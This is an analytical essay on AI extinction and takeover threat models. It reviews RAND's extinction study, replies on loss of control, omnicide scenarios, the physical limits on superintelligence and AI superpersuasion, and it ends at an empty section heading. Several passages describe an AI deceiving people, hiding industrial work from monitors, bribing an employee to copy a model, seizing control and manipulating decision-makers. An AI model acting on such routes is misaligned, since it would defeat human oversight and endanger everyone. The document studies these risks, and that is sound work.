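Karnofsky's AIs could win with most of humanity still alive. Killing everyone is much harder, and RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, examines what it would take. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario "in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because they thought humans were too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by finding one such scenario. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilization as success.

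They began with nuclear war. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, and the team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched them all. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would put up less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the full report as finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

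The team took disease more seriously. For a world of about 8.1 billion people, a disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave

$$8.1\times10^{9}\times(1-0.9999)=810{,}000$$

survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI that wanted extinction would have to deal with communities that had cut themselves off as soon as they saw what was happening. The team could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, and they did not rule it out.

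The last case was deliberately heating the planet with greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. Enough of them would leave nowhere to live, whereas people could survive ordinary climate change by moving, to the poles if necessary. An AI would have to arrange the gases' manufacture on an industrial scale and keep international monitors from noticing. RAND called this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

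So the study weakened the hypothesis but did not refute it. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a doubtful scenario doesn't count. Examining three methods can't confirm it either, because the claim that no scenario exists covers every method, including any that only a superintelligence would think of. The survivors in each case are also less reassuring than they first appear. RAND notes that a capable adversary might combine methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, whatever caused it.

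The team also drew up a list of what the AI would need:

1. It has human extinction as its objective.
2. It controls the key physical systems that create the threat.
3. It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide what it is doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It can keep going without people to maintain it, because it would still have survivors to find after society had collapsed.

Vermeer writes that an AI would fail without all four, in which case defenders need to deny it only one. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* offers similar reassurance by pointing to the many physical limits that a rogue AI would have to overcome. It describes "multiple natural checkpoints" at which researchers can reduce the danger by working on more pressing problems. A checkpoint helps only if somebody notices the system approaching it. People would probably notice robot-run power stations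 and chip factories, but they might well not notice that an AI had become good at hiding things.

RAND's own cases suggest that not every capability on the list is strictly necessary. Control of machines and influence over people can partly replace each other, since an AI with enough willing helpers needs fewer robots, and RAND accepts either as a way to act in the physical world. For the greenhouse gas case, The Sociable reports only three minimum capabilities: organising the manufacture, hiding it, and having the objective. The ability to run without people is missing, perhaps because gases that stay in the air for centuries would keep heating the planet even if the AI stopped working.

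Even a perfect list of requirements would not be enough to work out how likely extinction is. Suppose an AI has an even chance of meeting each of the four requirements. The chance that it meets them all is $0.5^4$, or about 6%, if they are independent. It is close to 50% if the same advance in ability brings all of them at once, and could be near zero if some of them tend to exclude each other. RAND also does not claim that the four are sufficient, so an AI that met them all might still fail to cause extinction. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, finds deep uncertainty throughout the subject, since extinction would require events that are very improbable or have never happened.

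The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors apply the same logic to survival. They examine an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, so each way a premise could fail is a "survival story". To estimate the probability of doom, they too have to supply the numbers themselves.

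Vermeer argues against shutting AI development down, because people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". He may be right, but this doesn't follow from the study. Weighing the benefits against a catastrophe requires at least a rough idea of how likely the catastrophe is, and the team deliberately did not offer one. His other recommendations don't have this problem, because fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the worst greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance would make the harms harder to cause, whoever attempted them.

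### Whether loss of control would come first

A month later the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, replied that RAND should have considered how hard it would be for an AI to take control, which it argued is much easier than killing everyone directly. People who seize power seldom do it by killing everybody. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million people. An AI might likewise take over by showing its strength and disabling those who could resist. Once it had lasting control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

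The Dutch example is weaker than the argument it supports. A German army was already in the country when the bombs fell, and most people could expect to survive a surrender. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries fought on, whereas an AI that had taken over the whole world would have no other countries left to fight it. But the occupiers depended on Dutch officials and workers to keep the country running, as would an AI that still needed people. The last item on RAND's list is what would make an AI's control permanent and extinction possible.

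The reply changes the scenario more than the list. Most of the difficulties RAND found arise because the AI has to finish before monitors catch it and because survivors hide from it. Lasting loss of control removes both difficulties. An AI that nobody can stop no longer needs secrecy, and it can spend decades building machines to replace its human maintainers. It still needs the objective, control of physical systems and, before the last people die, a way to run without them. But it could acquire these one at a time, whereas RAND's AI has to have everything ready while it is still hiding.

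RAND's hypothesis fares worse. One can describe a scenario in which an AI gains permanent control and later kills everyone, and if the first half is possible, it is hard to see what would prevent the second. But the Observatory did not show that the first half is possible. It called the matter speculative and said that much depends on whether one finds a particular scenario plausible. Its reply therefore refutes RAND's hypothesis only when combined with a sufficient set for takeover, such as Karnofsky's, and any doubt about that set applies to the reply as well.

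The two sides are also partly discussing different harms. RAND explicitly chose to study extinction. Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, lists human extinction and human disempowerment as separate catastrophes, and 810,000 survivors would not do much to reassure someone who worries mainly about disempowerment. Public debate tends to conflate the two. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and the collapse of civilization or loss of control to others. It reports that Elon Musk puts the chance of doom at around 20% and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10 to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Like the two directors who both said 20%, they may have different scenarios in mind.

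The minimum also differs from one harm to another. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do that, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, concealing its actions, getting into real-world systems, and escaping oversight and shutdown. RAND's list also includes concealment and access, but it adds the ability to run without people. A system could escape human control without that ability, while people still supplied its power, which would give them something to bargain with, at least for a time.

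### Answers to "But how?"

RAND's list starts with an objective, so it has no room for an extinction that nobody wants. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician in Toronto, give an example of one. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for people who hear warnings about extinction and ask "But how?" By omnicide they mean an event that kills all or almost all humans. They sort such events by who, if anyone, had an intent to kill, and tell one story for each answer:

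- Nobody. Robots win legal rights, take over almost all paid work and come to outnumber human voters. Farmland earns more under solar panels than under crops, and most people starve.
- States. Countries that no longer need each other's trade hand their defence to drones with fixed rules about when to strike back. Each counterattack crosses another red line, and the fighting spreads until almost everyone is dead.
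- Institutions. Robotics companies grow strong enough to defy governments, and civil wars break out. One company releases a disease and hopes to bargain with the vaccine, but the bargaining fails.
- Individuals. A group that wants humanity gone rehearses with AI help in simulated worlds, then carries out its plan.
- AI itself. An AI that runs a social media service bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over a more general system. The two AIs announce that they control the internet, a minority of humans side with them, and they win the war that follows. They kill the remaining people only after their robots can run an economy alone.

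Critch and Tsimerman call the five categories exhaustive. That description fits the categories better than it fits RAND's three methods, because either somebody meant to kill or nobody did. But the categories don't specify what the AI must be able to do. Each category also has only one story, and preventing the events in that story would not rule out other outcomes in the same category.

Only the starvation story bears on RAND's first requirement. RAND can answer that it called extinction implausible without intent only for the three methods it studied, and that an AI without the objective of extinction has no "extinction project" to fail at. Both answers are correct, but they limit the list to deliberate extinction. The starvation story would be hard to bring about, since courts, voters and landowners in most of the world would have to let it happen in plain view over several years. It shows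 that a route without intent is conceivable but gives no reason to think it likely. The story about AI itself follows the order the Existential Risk Observatory described, with control first and extinction later.

Critch and Tsimerman's definition of omnicide also covers more events than RAND's definition of extinction. They would call a disease that left 810,000 people alive an omnicide, while RAND would consider it a failed attempt at extinction.

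The stories vary a lot in how well they answer "But how?" The one about drones explains that leaders who can see the danger don't stop because backing down is difficult in practice and looks weak to voters. In the one about individuals, the group simply rehearses until it has solved every problem and then kills most or all of humanity. This leaves the question unanswered because it skips the step that RAND found so hard.

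The obvious remedy is to list what each step of a story requires, as RAND did for its methods. The AI takeover, for instance, depends on one employee who can copy a general AI system and pass it to an outsider without anyone else's approval. A company that required two people to approve every copy would block that step, unless the AI could afford to bribe the second person too.

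## The view that a scenario should begin with the limits on any intelligence

Scenario writers can always give the AI more intelligence or a bigger budget for bribes. Some researchers therefore begin with what no system could do, however clever or rich it was. A limit that holds for a mind with unlimited thinking power also holds for anything weaker, so nobody has to guess how capable a future system will be. It is hard, though, to get from such a general limit to a forecast about one company or one pandemic.

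### What physics and mathematics rule out

Genewein and colleagues allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of copies acting in parallel. They list six limits that even such a system would face:

- Physical law. Nothing carries information faster than light, and erasing information costs a minimum amount of energy. Physics also sets a maximum speed for computation and a maximum amount of information that a region of space can hold.
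- Real time. If a system cannot simulate an organism, an economy or the weather precisely enough, it has to run the experiment in the world and wait.
- Physical manipulation. Some arrangements of matter are impossible with finite space and energy. Building the possible ones takes time, energy and materials.
- Observability. Knowledge is incomplete and instruments have finite precision, which limits both prediction and control.
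- Complexity. Some problems take so many steps that no realistic computer could finish them.
- Logic. Some questions have no general method of solution. No program, for example, can tell for every other program whether it will ever stop running.

Several of these limits are too remote to matter in most scenarios. Light could carry a signal to the far side of the Earth in about 0.07 seconds, a delay that wouldn't hinder a plot that takes months. The maximum speed of computation is roughly $10^{50}$ bits per second for each kilogram of matter, far more than any data centre achieves. The limits of logic don't help the defenders either, because they apply to people as well.

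Complexity looks more serious, since many planning problems are hard in this sense, but the limit concerns finding the perfect answer in the worst case. A salesman who has to visit 60 cities and return home has about $7\times10^{79}$ possible routes, and the essayist Gwern discusses the argument that such steep growth makes very powerful AI impossible. Yet mathematicians have found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 points, and a delivery firm would be happy with a route 1% longer than the best. Parts of complexity theory are also conjecture, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the standard assumption that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it.

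Genewein and colleagues add a caveat that matters more than any limit on their list. They warn that the limits "do not easily allow for making predictions" about whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

The climate example shows why. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for separating carbon dioxide from air, which at today's concentration is about 0.44 gigajoules a tonne. The air holds roughly 1,100 billion tonnes more than it did before industry, so removing the excess would take at least

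$$1.1\times10^{12}\ \text{t}\times0.44\times10^{9}\ \text{J/t}\approx5\times10^{20}\ \text{J}$$

This is less energy than the world uses in a year, so the project is physically possible. But real machines need many times the minimum, and the oceans would release more of the gas as the machines removed it from the air. Somebody would also have to build the machines and find somewhere to store the carbon. Whether a superintelligence could arrange all this depends mostly on how much money, factory capacity and permission it would have, which the six limits don't cover.

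In theory, intelligence itself also has an upper limit, because no agent can score higher on the Legg-Hutter measure than a mathematical agent called AIXI. Marcus Hutter, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, devised AIXI, which no computer can run. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones, revises the weights as it observes more, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Even AIXI starts without knowing what environment it is in and has to use some of its actions to find out. A perfect reasoner in the two-hour chat would know about the accounts employee only what it had learned beforehand and what she typed.

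### Chaos and the limits of prediction

The most developed argument of this kind is about observability. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) look for tasks that even unlimited intelligence would do badly, and find some in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially.

Suppose a forecaster measures such a system with a small initial error $\delta$. After a time $t$ the error has grown to about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches $\Delta$, the largest error the forecaster can accept. Setting $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ equal to $\Delta$ and solving for the time gives

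$$t=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Precision appears only inside the logarithm, so improving it buys little time. If errors grow tenfold a day, $\lambda$ is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 per day. An instrument that measures a million times better then extends the forecast by

$$\frac{\ln 10^{6}}{\ln 10}=6\ \text{days}$$

and another six days would require measuring a million times better again. Heninger and Johnson's main example is the weather. Simulations are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten they do worse than a guess from the location's historical climate.

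Under this formula, a forecaster could still predict as far ahead as they liked by measuring precisely enough. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed a stricter limit for systems with motion on many scales. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* quotes his claim that their forecasting horizon "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". This can happen if smaller disturbances grow faster. In an invented example, a disturbance the size of a storm takes seven days to affect the whole globe. One half as wide takes three and a half days to reach the size of the storm, and each step further down takes half as long as the step above it. The total time never exceeds fourteen days, however small the first disturbance. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe simulations in which tiny disturbances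 also take about two weeks to reach the largest planetary scales.

If brains are chaotic too, nobody could fully predict a person. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), from the same investigation, finds mixed evidence. Single neurons can behave chaotically in conditions close to those in a living animal. Brain activity during an epileptic seizure is clearly chaotic, and uncertainty about it doubles in less than half a second. Researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, and that this would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control of anyone.

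Most takeover scenarios don't need that kind of control. The adviser in the boardroom only needs most of the nine directors to keep following advice that has served them well, and people's habits are relatively predictable. It doesn't need to know what a director will say on a particular day. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable even when its exact path isn't, though they add that in messier systems the statistics may also change without warning.

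### Controlling what nobody can predict

The strongest criticism of the argument concerned pinball. *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a companion essay, argues that there must be a ceiling on how well anyone can play, because the ball's path becomes unpredictable after about a dozen bounces. The essay also admits that professionals do very well. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that scores points and brings it back, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the table. According to one reader, they can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because of fatigue.

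Another commenter gave the general reason, which is that fast correction can substitute for foresight. The hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would disperse in milliseconds without control. Relatively simple control systems can hold it because they react before errors have time to grow. Speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can partly replace one another. The commenter added that a player who cared only about the score would also consider using magnets, opening the back of the machine or paying a professional to play.

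A system that can choose how to pursue its goal can choose a method to which the limit does not apply. If it can't forecast an election, it may be able to become a trusted adviser to both candidates and so have influence whoever wins.

These replies show that "unpredictable" does not imply "uncontrollable", but they all assume access. A pinball player can do nothing without the flippers. According to AI Impacts, a controller can steer a chaotic system only if it can make changes of the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and make them before the path has drifted far. If the brain amplifies atomic noise up to behaviour, a controller would have to act at the atomic scale inside the skull. If some level in between averages the noise out, outside influences matter more, and those may be within the controller's reach. The two-hour chat gives the system some of this access,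 because it sees each of the employee's answers before it writes the next message. It could not correct itself in this way if it could send her only one letter.

A large enough handicap can defeat any player, as with the chess engines that started without a queen. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* describes a chess superintelligence with only its king and pawns, and one defender of the pinball essay made the same point about Go. Another commenter replied that an AI "doesn't need to beat physics, it just needs to beat humans". This seems right for contests. Unpredictable weather, for example, hinders both armies, and the one that reacts faster may gain from it.

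### Diminishing returns to intelligence

A milder view is that more intelligence always helps, but helps less once something else is scarce. Dario Amodei made this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 on the benefits AI could bring, and *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) reproduces the main passage. Economists ask how much one more unit of labour or land would add to output if everything else stayed the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same about intelligence. If $Y$ is progress on some task and $I$ is the intelligence applied to it, the marginal return to intelligence is

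$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial I}$$

with all other inputs held fixed. A scenario writer would then want to know what those other inputs are and when they run short.

*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive model of the idea, sets out the five limiting factors that Amodei names: experiments take real time, some problems need data that nobody has yet, some systems are intrinsically complex, people may resist a change or be indispensable to the process, and physical laws can't be broken. Most of these overlap with the DeepMind list, but that list doesn't include people's resistance, which probably varies most from one scenario to another.

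Amodei uses the idea to argue against two extremes. He rejects the view that a superintelligence would transform the world at once, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He finds it equally implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster. He expects intelligence to find ways round many of the obstacles in time, so the question is how quickly and in what order. He also thinks AI will probably be used to build better AI, but that this will have less effect than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will increasingly determine the speed of progress.

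In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the essay, a reader objects that Amodei describes AIs about as able as the best humans and perhaps a hundred times faster, but gives no reason why progress would stop there. The objection is fair, because even if more intelligence stops helping at one level, a much more intelligent AI might still find a way to manage with less of whatever is scarce.

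Drug trials show how far greater intelligence could speed up research. If one candidate drug in ten passes its trial, researchers need ten trials on average to find one that works. A system that chose candidates well enough for half of them to pass would need only two. With enough money and patients, it could also run several trials at once and find a good drug in about the time one trial takes. But if each trial has to follow patients for five years, the search still takes at least that long. The system could shorten it further only by finding an earlier sign of the result, such as a blood test that reliably predicts who will recover.

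In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 essay on risks, Amodei keeps his 2024 definition of "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He first used this definition to discuss benefits, but now uses it to mark the level at which AI raises concerns for civilization.

The limiting factors do not transfer as easily from beneficial uses to harmful ones. Trials, regulators and doctors slow the release of a new medicine, but someone who wants to release a disease doesn't need permission or a safe product. Secrecy, however, creates shortages that a hospital doesn't have. In RAND's scenario of deliberate heating, the AI had to hide industrial production from international monitors, which would limit whom it could hire and where it could build. A writer who borrows Amodei's factors should therefore reassess each one for the harm in question.

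### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place the main limits outside the AI itself. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, whose large effects came gradually and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that debates about superintelligence confuse capability with power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. They worry that greater capability will bring AI systems more power, and that more power will lead to a loss of control. In their account, people who fear superintelligence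 give up on keeping capable systems from becoming powerful, and try instead to make sure that an all-powerful system would have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the power that capable systems gain, for example by giving each system only the access its task requires, auditing it and making its actions reversible.

The company example supports the distinction, because the system was equally capable in both versions and the directors gave it power by letting it read their papers and taking its advice for a year. The example also shows a weakness, since nobody forced the directors to do this. The board's habits limited the system at first, then became the source of its influence.

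Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades. Companies have to turn a new method into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to rearrange their work. Electricity hardly showed in the productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around it.

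They also answer the suggestion that AI could get round slow experiments by running many at once. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but it took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Much of what an organization knows is unwritten, and privacy rules may stop one hospital's AI from learning from another's patients. Societies will probably not let anyone rapidly scale up experiments on people, either. So it may be possible to run many copies of an AI well before they are allowed to learn in parallel.

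This is good evidence about products that people adopt openly and can refuse, but weaker evidence about a system that acts in secret or steals what it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, which leaves out one way Karnofsky's AIs might find a safe headquarters. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the system. The phrase "and should be" makes the claim partly a recommendation, which people might not follow.

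### Are people already near the ceiling?

Narayanan and Kapoor also think there are few real-world mental tasks at which AI could outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They argue that in many other tasks, people are already close to the best possible result and chance causes most of the remaining error. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

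A little arithmetic shows what such a ceiling would look like in forecasting. Suppose that, on all the available evidence, a candidate has a probability $p$ of winning, and a forecaster states a probability $q$. A common way to score the forecast is to square the gap between $q$ and the result, counting a win as one and a loss as zero. The expected score, where lower is better, is

$$(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

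Skill can remove the term $(q-p)^2$ but not the remainder. If $p$ is 0.7, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and someone who says 0.6 scores 0.22. That advantage of 0.01 is small, but it could still be worth a lot to a system that placed thousands of bets.

Scott Alexander objected that there was no reason for evolution to have brought human forecasting to the highest possible level. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that their claim wasn't about biology, since people forecast with tools, data and training. They added that the irreducible error isn't fixed, because better polling leads to better forecasts.

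This clears up the misunderstanding but makes the limit less useful in scenarios. If the floor depends on the data, a system with better data has a lower floor. An outsider may see a 70% chance that the board will replace its chief executive, while an adviser who talks privately to all nine directors may have good reason to say 95%. The claim is most plausible when both sides have the same information, and in many takeover stories they don't. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit they have not settled how much to allow for human weaknesses such as limited patience, which could matter a great deal over a year of daily conversations.

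*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, counts the forecasting and persuasion predictions among those that events have already falsified or soon will. Both predictions can be proved wrong, unlike most claims about superintelligence. Forecasting tournaments can test the first, but testing the second requires experiments in which people stand to lose something if they are persuaded.

### The position in November 2026

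Narayanan and Kapoor have since restated their position with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on its capabilities. They want to take both AI's potential and the bottlenecks seriously, and complain that most people do only one or the other. Some expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, while others treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make the technology fit them.

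Kapoor and colleagues link to Amodei's 2024 essay, which predicts a century of progress compressed into a few years, as an example of the belief that obstacles will be overcome. Amodei introduced marginal returns to intelligence in the same essay. He and they agree on many of the obstacles and differ mainly over how long each will last.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) describes the view that Kapoor and colleagues oppose, which is that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, superintelligence will quickly follow, and the world will change radically soon afterwards. Williams points out that each of these claims combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Someone can accept much of the direction and reject the speed, which helps explain how Narayanan and Kapoor could plan a joint statement with the AI 2027 team, who published a well-known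 forecast of imminent superintelligence.

Their treatment of self-improvement has changed more. In 2025 they hardly discussed AI that automates AI research, because they thought that improving a system's design would not remove bottlenecks outside it. They conceded that such self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. Kapoor and colleagues now list measuring progress towards self-improvement first on their research agenda. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

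They also start their analysis from bottlenecks. When somebody objects that AI won't cure diseases quickly because clinical trials take years, they ask how to make trials faster, perhaps through computer simulation or different rules. Institutional limits are therefore not upper bounds in the way the speed of light is, because people can remove them, and competition will often give them a reason to. A scenario in which the AI fails because regulators need five years, or because the board meets only once a month, should explain why nobody has already changed those arrangements.

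## How persuasive a superintelligence could be

An AI held up by a slow regulator or a monthly board meeting might persuade the people in charge to change the process. Most takeover scenarios depend on persuasion at some point, because a system without a body or money needs somebody to act for it. People who expect such a system to win often credit it with "superpersuasion", meaning persuasive ability beyond that of the best humans. Claims about superpersuasion vary widely in strength, since some people picture an ordinary conversation after which the listener mysteriously agrees, while others include blackmail, bribery, deception and drugs. One forum commenter was certain for a year and a half that superpersuasion made no sense, until a friend explained that all of these counted.

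### From the car dealership to remote control

A scale posted on an online forum in 2026 separates the claims into five levels and splits the fourth in two:

- Subhuman. The system persuades less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman. It can convince people of a well-supported idea that it is explaining, but it couldn't talk them into a romantic getaway.
- Ordinary human. It does about as well as the best salesman at the local car dealership.
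- Charismatic leader. It matches the most persuasive people in history, such as Steve Jobs, Hitler or Rasputin. A salesman moves a customer from a Ford to a Toyota, but a leader of this kind can get people to devote their lives to a cause.
- Hypnotic, through scale. It has the skill of a charismatic leader, fits its message to each listener or speaks to huge numbers of them, and steers them all towards the same goal.
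- Hypnotic, through method. It gets people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible or spooky.
- Arbitrary control. It can make people do anything their bodies are capable of. It plays a noise like an old modem and the listener's arm moves an inch to the left, or it plays another and the listener picks up an axe.

The author would be surprised by anything above the personalised or multiplied charismatic leader, and very surprised by arbitrary control.

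The scale is useful, but its levels don't all measure the same thing. The first three rank skill at persuading one listener. The fourth adds more listeners, which requires copies of the system and access to people, but no greater skill. The top two concern how far people will act out of character. A system with the skill of a car salesman that talked to a hundred million people every day might have more influence than Rasputin did, but it has no obvious place on the scale.

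A superintelligence would not automatically reach even the lower levels of the scale. A mother can get her grown-up children to send flowers on Mother's Day partly because she will be sad if they don't, but they can close the laptop on a chatbot. The scale's author also points out that early cinema audiences crouched when a filmed train came towards them, yet better films never sent audiences running for the exits, because people know they are in a cinema. These limits matter most when listeners know the speaker is a machine and are wary of it. A system that writes under a human name avoids them until somebody checks, and a director who has profited from an AI's advice for a year may trust it more than they trust a colleague.

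### Why people may be far from the ceiling

Those who expect AI to be very persuasive start from people who were extraordinarily good at persuasion. Scott Alexander lists three in ascending order: L. Ron Hubbard, who founded Scientology; Hitler, who joined a party of about fifty-five members and later ruled Germany; and Muhammad, who began by converting his family and friends. Alexander thinks anyone who claims that an ability stops at the highest level yet observed has to show why. Socrates, for example, might have supposed that nothing could be colder than an Athenian winter. Physicists later found the lower limit of temperature through theory and careful experiment, but nobody has done anything similar for persuasion.

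This is a good reason not to assume that Hubbard or Hitler marks the limit of persuasiveness. It doesn't show how much more persuasive anyone could be, or whether a machine could surpass them.

A further argument is that a system could combine what different persuaders do well. Each great salesman or preacher fails with most people, but most people may be susceptible to somebody. Suppose ten persuaders with different styles can each win over a tenth of the population. If their successes are independent, the share of people whom at least one of them could win over is

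$$1-(1-0.1)^{10}\approx 0.65$$

If ten styles of persuasion each work on a different tenth of listeners, a system that had mastered all ten and could tell which one suited each listener would be far more persuasive than any one style. If all ten work on the same suggestible tenth, combining them adds nothing. The actual overlap is probably somewhere in between. The system also has to choose the right style early, because a listener who has already rejected nine pitches will not hear the tenth with an open mind.

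A machine would have other advantages. It needn't get tired or lose its temper, it could think at length between sentences, and it could rehearse a conversation thousands of times against a simulated listener, though how much rehearsal helped would depend on how accurate the simulation was. A persuader may wait weeks to learn whether somebody has really changed their mind, whereas a computer can check each result in chess or mathematics immediately. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users could learn a lot from what they do after a conversation, but mostly about small decisions, and it is unclear how well those lessons would apply to a boardroom coup.

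### Ten words, and a year of them

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave the best-known objection in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He was confident that even the greatest intelligence in the universe could not "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself". "Words don't work that way," he added. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed.

They are very likely right, and this is a sensible reply to anyone who believes in arbitrary control. But Caplan chose a very hard case, with a tiny message, an unwilling listener and an act that almost nothing would induce him to commit. The five words "the house is on fire" will get a person out of bed and into the street at three in the morning if the person believes them. The effect of a message depends on what the speaker requests and whether the listener has reason to trust the speaker. We can infer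 little from Caplan's example about the effect of a year of useful conversation that ends in a modest request.

His point is one case of a more general limit, which is that the channel is narrow. An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, so the accounts employee could read at most about 29,000 words in her two hours, the length of a very short novel, and fewer if she spends time typing replies. Greater intelligence would not raise that limit, though voice and video would let the system convey more than text does. The channel also carries little information back to the system about her. The forum scale's author compares this to attacking a computer through its screen. Two machines can show identical pixels while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack on one would generally fail on the other.

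Examples of direct control over brains all seem to involve much better access than ordinary conversation provides. Researchers have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but this required putting light-sensitive proteins into the cells and shining light on the brain. Image-recognition programs can misread a picture after changes that no human would notice, and attackers find those changes most easily when they can inspect the program's internal settings. Hypnotists use only words, but they work mainly with suggestible people who want to take part, and it is widely accepted that they can't make their subjects do just anything. An AI might discover principles that hypnotists have missed, but controlling an unwilling subject is a different and harder problem than getting more out of a willing one.

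### What evolution suggests

Humans have persuaded each other for as long as they have had language, and those who did it well probably gained allies and mates. Evolution put no comparable pressure on the ability to do algebra, so some people expect machines to surpass humans at mathematics long before they do at persuasion. But for the same reason that Alexander gave about forecasting, this order wouldn't mean that humans are near the limit of persuasive ability.

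Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research agency CNRS and author of *Not Born Yesterday*, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If listening usually did harm, listeners would evolve to ignore what they heard. Chimpanzees, which have little reason to trust each other, generally take no notice when a person points to where something is. Humans can accept far more information because they check whether it fits what they know, whether the argument is good and whether the source has been reliable. Mercier calls this "open vigilance".

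Wiblin raised the worry that these defences evolved for a different world, just as human appetites did not evolve for nacho-cheese Doritos. Mercier replied that, given endless cheap calories, even most overweight people miss their target by only about 10%. But an error of that size is enough to make many people ill. A review of *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that writers have greatly exaggerated human gullibility, but finds Mercier much less convincing when he argues that vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful. Vigilance that works on average can also fail with particular people, and a persuader that can choose its targets will look for them.

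Mercier expects AI persuasion to level off not far above the most charismatic humans. He thinks the main bottleneck is attention, because the internet already holds more articles than anyone will read and even a brilliant book by an AI would find few readers. People who suspect a trick also tend to stop listening. He concedes that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade many more of his readers if he could talk to each of them and answer their objections. He doubts only that anyone could do this at scale, since people have so little time. That doubt looks weaker now that hundreds of millions of people consult chatbots by choice. Attention remains a problem for an AI that nobody has asked for advice, such as one that messages strangers.

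### Was it charisma or circumstance?

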